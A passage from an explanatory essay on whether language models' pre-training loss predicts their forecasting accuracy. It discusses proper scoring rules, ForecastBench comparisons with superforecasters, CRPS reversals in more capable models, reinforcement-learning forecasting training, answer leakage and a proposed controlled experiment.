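The first term is zero only if p equals q. The second is the uncertainty in the event, which no forecaster can remove. If q is 0.6, the expected score is 0.24 for a forecast of 60% and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. The expected logarithmic score splits the same way, and for a language model the two parts are the reducible and irreducible loss. Pre-training therefore pushes a model towards accurate probabilities, at least for the next token.

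The two scores can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose ten events all happen. Forecaster A gave nine of them a 95% chance and the tenth 1%, while forecaster B gave all ten 65%. A has the better Brier score (0.100 against 0.123) but the worse logarithmic score (0.51 against 0.43), because the logarithmic score penalizes near-certain mistakes much more heavily.

The choice of scoring rule affects real models too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports training versions of one model by reinforcement learning, each with a different proper score as the reward, and testing them on 965 new questions. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score. The version trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the best calibration, meaning its probabilities matched the actual frequencies most closely. The versions also generated different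 amounts of text during training, so the reward may not explain all the differences.

### One token in a thousand

Average loss barely changes when a model improves only on rare tokens, and very few tokens state how an event turned out. Suppose one token in 1,000 does, and a better model gives those tokens a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6. The loss on them falls by ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.288 nats, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0003 nats. If the same improvement carried over to forecasts of events that then happened, the Brier score on those events would drop from 0.16 to 0.04.

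A change of 0.0003 nats is far too small to predict. Even the 0.7% error that Gadre and colleagues achieved in forecasting loss is about 0.0175 nats at a loss of about 2.5 nats, which is some 60 times as large.

Predicting most tokens that state an outcome doesn't test foresight. An article may describe the celebrations at one party's headquarters before it names the winner of the election, and a model can infer the name from that description. A forecaster has to give a probability weeks before the result, without such clues. A model could become much better at inferring outcomes from context and hardly improve at forecasting them.

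Training loss could still correlate with forecasting accuracy. Loss correlates with many benchmark scores even though little of the pre-training text looks like the benchmarks, probably because the same knowledge helps a model predict the text and do well on the benchmarks. For example, knowing how often governments lose elections should help a model predict both the text of political journalism and the results of elections.

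*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) compared models' perplexity on Wikipedia text with how often they preferred a true statement to similar false ones. The two were highly correlated overall, but there were exceptions when comparing models from different families. GPT-J-6B had a slightly lower perplexity than the much larger OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) but chose the true statement less often (53.5% of the time against 57.7%). These statements were about things already known, so the correlation could be different for forecasting.

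### Training computation and ForecastBench

The best-known test of AI forecasting is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks, forecasters receive hundreds of yes-or-no questions about future events. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of riots. The institute compares AI models with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

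In its first round of tests, in 2024, the institute plotted Brier scores against estimates of the computation used to train each model. The fitted line was

Brier score = 0.844 − 0.01213 × ln C

where C is the number of arithmetic operations. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the score by 0.028. The line reaches the superforecasters' score of 0.096 at about 6.5 × 10^26 operations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.7 × 10^25 to 8.7 × 10^28, a range of almost 900-fold.

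This only weakly supports using loss as a predictor. The correlation of −0.67 was barely significant (p = 0.046), which implies that the fit included only about nine models. More computation generally means lower loss, but these models came from different companies and differed in their data and post-training. The best-scoring models had also seen the crowd's forecasts for the market questions. Ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, had almost the same correlation with forecasting scores (−0.68), and those ratings also reflect post-training.

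The extrapolation from computation was also somewhat optimistic. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, about 70% of the projected amount. But in October 2025, when Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported new results, no model on the leaderboard had caught up with the superforecasters. The best was GPT-4.5, with 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. (These figures allow for the difficulty of the questions, so they aren't comparable with those from 2024.)

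Bastani and colleagues also extrapolated by date. The best models were improving by 0.016 points a year, which put parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute reported likely parity in July 2026, within that interval, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

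Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets improving systems against a fixed human baseline. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company, so it has a stake in the matter, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

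Another objection is that the systems receive market prices with half of the questions. GPT-4.5's answers to these questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, so it was mostly copying them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the prices they were given. After a correction for the number of tests, none had, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

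A separate contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, which used a live human team, had a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

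If developers published comparable training losses, a relation between loss and forecasting skill would be easiest to find on ForecastBench's baseline leaderboard, which is for models without tools, extra training or market prices. Scores there on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year in October 2025, faster than on the main leaderboard. Specialised systems are unsuitable for studying this relation. Cassi's system, for example, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models, and none of these steps changes any model's pre-training loss.

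### Models that stop reading in a given year

Finance researchers have built language models whose training text ends at a known date, so that they can test predictions on the past. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, February 2025) introduced two series of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with one version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

He and colleagues tested the models on stock returns. For each company and trading day, a language model converted the news headlines into a list of numbers. A separate regression, fitted only to earlier months, used those numbers to predict the next day's return. They then simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest predictions and betting against the tenth with the lowest, from 2008 to 2023. They judged the results by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free investment divided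 by how much the returns vary.

The dated models predicted returns about as well as Llama 3.1, a much larger model trained on recent text. A better language model therefore doesn't necessarily produce better predictions, because the regression can compensate for a weaker model. The experiment also doesn't test the language model's own probabilities, because the predictions come from the regression.

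Validation loss fell from one yearly version to the next, but He and colleagues did not plot returns against it. Such a plot would be hard to interpret because each version was trained on more text as well as more recent text. The loss fell sharply with the 2013 version, the first to include pages from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web. They attribute the drop to more diverse data, but ChronoBERT's validation text also comes from Common Crawl, so the loss may have fallen simply because the training text became more like the validation text.

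### When more capable models forecast worse

Forecasting skill can rise or fall with a model's general ability, depending on how forecasts are scored. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. They measured general ability with Epoch AI's capability index.

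Their first test used simulated games of Freeciv, in which computer players build rival empires. The models read a report on the state of a game and forecast, for example, how much money one empire would have later. For some questions they gave the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and for others they gave five percentiles of the future value, from the 10th to the 90th, to describe its distribution.

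Merrill and colleagues scored the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, y is the actual value, and the bracket equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. This amounts to adding up the Brier scores at every possible threshold, so lower is better.

More capable models had worse CRPS at the longest horizon, with a rank correlation of −0.42 between ability and accuracy, but they did better on the yes-or-no questions about the same games, with a correlation of +0.45. The type of question didn't cause this difference, because the correlations also had opposite signs when the researchers scored the same percentile forecasts both ways. For the four quantities that often decline, the correlation was +0.50 with Brier scores and −0.51 with CRPS.

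The same forecast can be better on one score and worse on the other. In an invented example, two models forecast the number of cases of a disease, and the actual number is 120.

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 90 cases | 50% | 20% |
| Probability of 130 cases | 50% | 60% |
| Probability of 1,000 cases | 0% | 20% |
| Brier score for "more than 100 cases" | 0.25 | 0.04 |
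| CRPS | 10.0 | 42.4 |

The bold model correctly predicts that cases will exceed 100, and its Brier score at that threshold is the same whether it predicts 130 cases or 1,000. CRPS also depends on how far the forecast is from the outcome, and most of the bold model's penalty comes from the range between 130 and 1,000.

Merrill and colleagues found this pattern in the real forecasts. More capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the growth, while the 10th percentile hardly changed relative to the outcomes. In the games, the average model's 90th percentile exceeded the outcome only 61% of the time, when it should have done so 90% of the time. More capable models came closer to 90%, but their misses were larger when growth stopped.

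The effect requires rapid growth. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially before an intervention stopped them, the correlation was −0.62. When growth was linear, it was +0.61, even though those series also dropped suddenly. Historical data gave similar results to the exponential simulations: −0.54 for COVID-19 cases, −0.67 for American house prices before the 2008 crisis and −0.59 for hyperinflation. The researchers chose those three cases because they knew the trend had broken. Their fairest test used every suitable measles season in the United States from 1928 to 1962, and the correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. They found no reversal for influenza, which grows less explosively.

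In most of these tests, the prompts contained only numbers, with no description of what they measured. Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive, but naming the country had no effect for hyperinflation. The COVID-19 result may be partly due to memorization, since the training data probably included text about the pandemic.

### Size and post-training in Llama 3.1

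One part of the study comes close to testing pre-training loss. Merrill and colleagues compared the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training. They gave each model 60 days of numbers with no instructions and had it continue the series ten times, which produced a distribution of forecasts. The table shows the median CRPS 210 days ahead, over 100 epidemics and 100 series with steady linear growth.

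| Series and model | Before post-training | After post-training | Series whose error grew at least tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| Epidemic, 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |
| Linear, 70 billion | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0% |
| Linear, 405 billion | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0% |

The larger model almost certainly has the lower pre-training loss, since Meta trained both on similar data. Yet before any post-training, its median error on the epidemics was more than three times the smaller model's. Post-training made both models' forecasts worse, and the larger model's much worse. In forecasts sixteen days ahead, these differences had not yet appeared.

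This result comes from a single pair of model sizes on artificial data, and the failures are extreme. The simulated populations had at most a million people, but the average error of the post-trained 405-billion-parameter model was about 10^16 cases, even after the researchers removed the largest and smallest tenth of the errors. A forecaster who knew that the numbers were infections could rule out such values. Post-training here covers several stages that Meta doesn't release separately, so the experiment can't show which of them made the forecasts worse.

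The result still matters for predicting forecasting performance from loss. For the same models, a curve fitted to Brier scores on ordinary yes-or-no questions might slope in the opposite direction from one fitted to long-range CRPS. ForecastBench planned to add percentile questions in autumn 2026, which would let researchers check this on current events.

### Training a model to forecast

A developer can change a model's forecasts a great deal after pre-training, with fairly little compute. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a forecasting model, OpenForecaster, trained by reinforcement learning on 52,183 questions. The final run took about 1,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. Pre-training Gadre and colleagues' largest model, which is small by current standards, took about 17,000 hours on an older type of graphics processor.

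Such training can even remove the advantage of a larger model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis that appeared online in June 2026, describes training Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 512 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each question came with a short news summary written by another AI model. The reward depended on how close the forecast was to the market price. The table gives the average cross-entropy relative to that price, where lower is better.

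| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | 0.62 | not trained |

The smallest model started far behind but ended level with the largest. Levy concludes that the information in the summaries was now limiting performance, since a larger model can't use facts it doesn't have. With longer summaries, Claude improved more than the small models did, which fits this explanation.

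Part of the plateau may come from the measure. A forecaster who copied the market price exactly would still not score zero. At a price of 10%, for example, the score would be 0.33 nats, the entropy of that price. Models near this minimum can't differ much in score. Levy also trained each model size only twice, and the two 7-billion-parameter runs differed so much that a moderate effect of size could have gone unnoticed.

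The market prices mattered for the training too. When Levy instead rewarded models for matching the actual outcomes, they learned to answer 50% to every question. A single outcome is a noisy signal, because a forecast of 17% for rolling a six is correct but looks bad whenever a six comes up. Levy later noted that a flaw in the training method, unknown at the time, may have contributed to this failure.

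### Current information, averaging and recalibration

Pre-training loss also can't reflect information a model gets after its training ends. A model whose training data stops in January may have learned a lot about elections but will have no record of a candidate's withdrawal in June. Searching the news should fix this, but only if the model finds the right articles and weighs them sensibly. Access to news did not improve forecasts in ForecastBench's first tests, though the leading systems now depend on it.

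Averaging several forecasts improves accuracy without changing any of the models. Suppose two forecasts for an event are 50% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The averaged forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. Because the Brier score is a squared error, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. It can still score worse than the best forecaster, so the choice of forecasters matters. In the Metaculus contest, the team of ten top bots was 0.26 points behind the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind.

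Recalibration corrects probabilities that are systematically too high or too low, without changing the model. Levy found that when DeepSeek R1 gave an event a 60% to 70% chance, it happened only about half the time. Replacing 65% with 50% on those questions would lower their average Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225. About a fifth of the model's forecasts were in that range, so its overall score would improve by 0.0045. At the rate Bastani and colleagues estimated, that much improvement on ForecastBench takes more than three months.

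### When the answer is in the training data

The quickest way to test a forecaster is on questions that have already been settled, but the answers may be in the model's training data. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives the example of a question posed on July 1, 2026 about British economic growth, which an official release settled on August 13. A model trained on text from September might reproduce the figure from its training data. Restricting its searches to older documents would not help, because the figure would already be stored in the model's parameters. The forecast date therefore has to be later than the end of the training data.

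Search can also leak answers. A web page about an election may have changed since the forecast date, and a search engine may rank pages by what later turned out to be important. Levy tried a tool that shows Wikipedia articles only as they were before a given date. *AI forecasting in 2026* rejects published claims of superhuman accuracy on settled questions as inconclusive, partly because many of the researchers making them admit to problems with leaks. Epoch AI points out that ForecastBench avoids leaks because nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer.

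Leaks would be particularly misleading in a study of loss. A model with more recent training data has lower loss on recent text, and that data also contains more of the answers to the forecasting questions. Plotting forecasting accuracy against loss would therefore give a convincing curve even if none of the models could forecast. A milder version of the problem remains without leaks, since a model whose training data ends last month has more current background information than one whose data ends a year ago.

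The effect of leaks depends on the task. He et al. found that their dated models and Llama 3.1 performed similarly at predicting stock returns, and concluded that leaks had a modest effect there. Headlines about a company rarely identify a particular day's return, whereas thousands of documents repeat who won an election.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would compare models trained on the same mixture of text, with the same final date, that differed only in size and length of training. Their losses would then vary while their access to recent events stayed the same. ChronoGPT shows that researchers can filter training text by date, but it has only one model per year, and the test would need several sizes for a single year.

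The researchers would measure each model's loss on general text from before the final date and on news published after it. The loss on later news might predict forecasting skill better, because the model can't have memorised those events. They would then ask questions about later events, using the same prompt for every model, and take the forecast from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". This works even for models without post-training.

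Every model would answer once without documents and once with documents from before the forecast date. All the models would get the same documents instead of searching for their own, so that skill at searching wouldn't affect the result. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) already provides something similar, with a fixed collection of documents, limits on the number of searches, and runs with and without tools. Some questions should ask for percentiles of quantities that might grow quickly, with the answers scored by CRPS, since Brier scores alone could hide the failures that Merrill and colleagues found.

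The number of questions determines how small an effect the test could detect. Suppose the difference between two models' Brier scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. With the 230 events in *Forecast-Dojo*, the average difference would have a standard error of 0.013, just small enough to detect the difference of 0.028 that ForecastBench's line predicts for a tenfold increase in computation. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 1,600 questions, and more if many of them concerned the same few events.

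The researchers would fit a curve to the smaller models' results and use it to predict the largest model's scores before testing it. If the prediction were accurate, they could train a second family on a different mixture of data, such as one with more news, and compare models from the two families that have the same loss. If their scores matched, a developer could rely on the loss alone. Otherwise, each mixture would need its own curve, as Gadre and colleagues found for ordinary benchmarks. The researchers could also give all the models the same forecasting training and repeat the test to see whether the differences between sizes persist. Levy's results make that doubtful when information is scarce.

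If the training text ended in December 2024, the questions could cover events in 2025 and 2026, and the answers would be available immediately.
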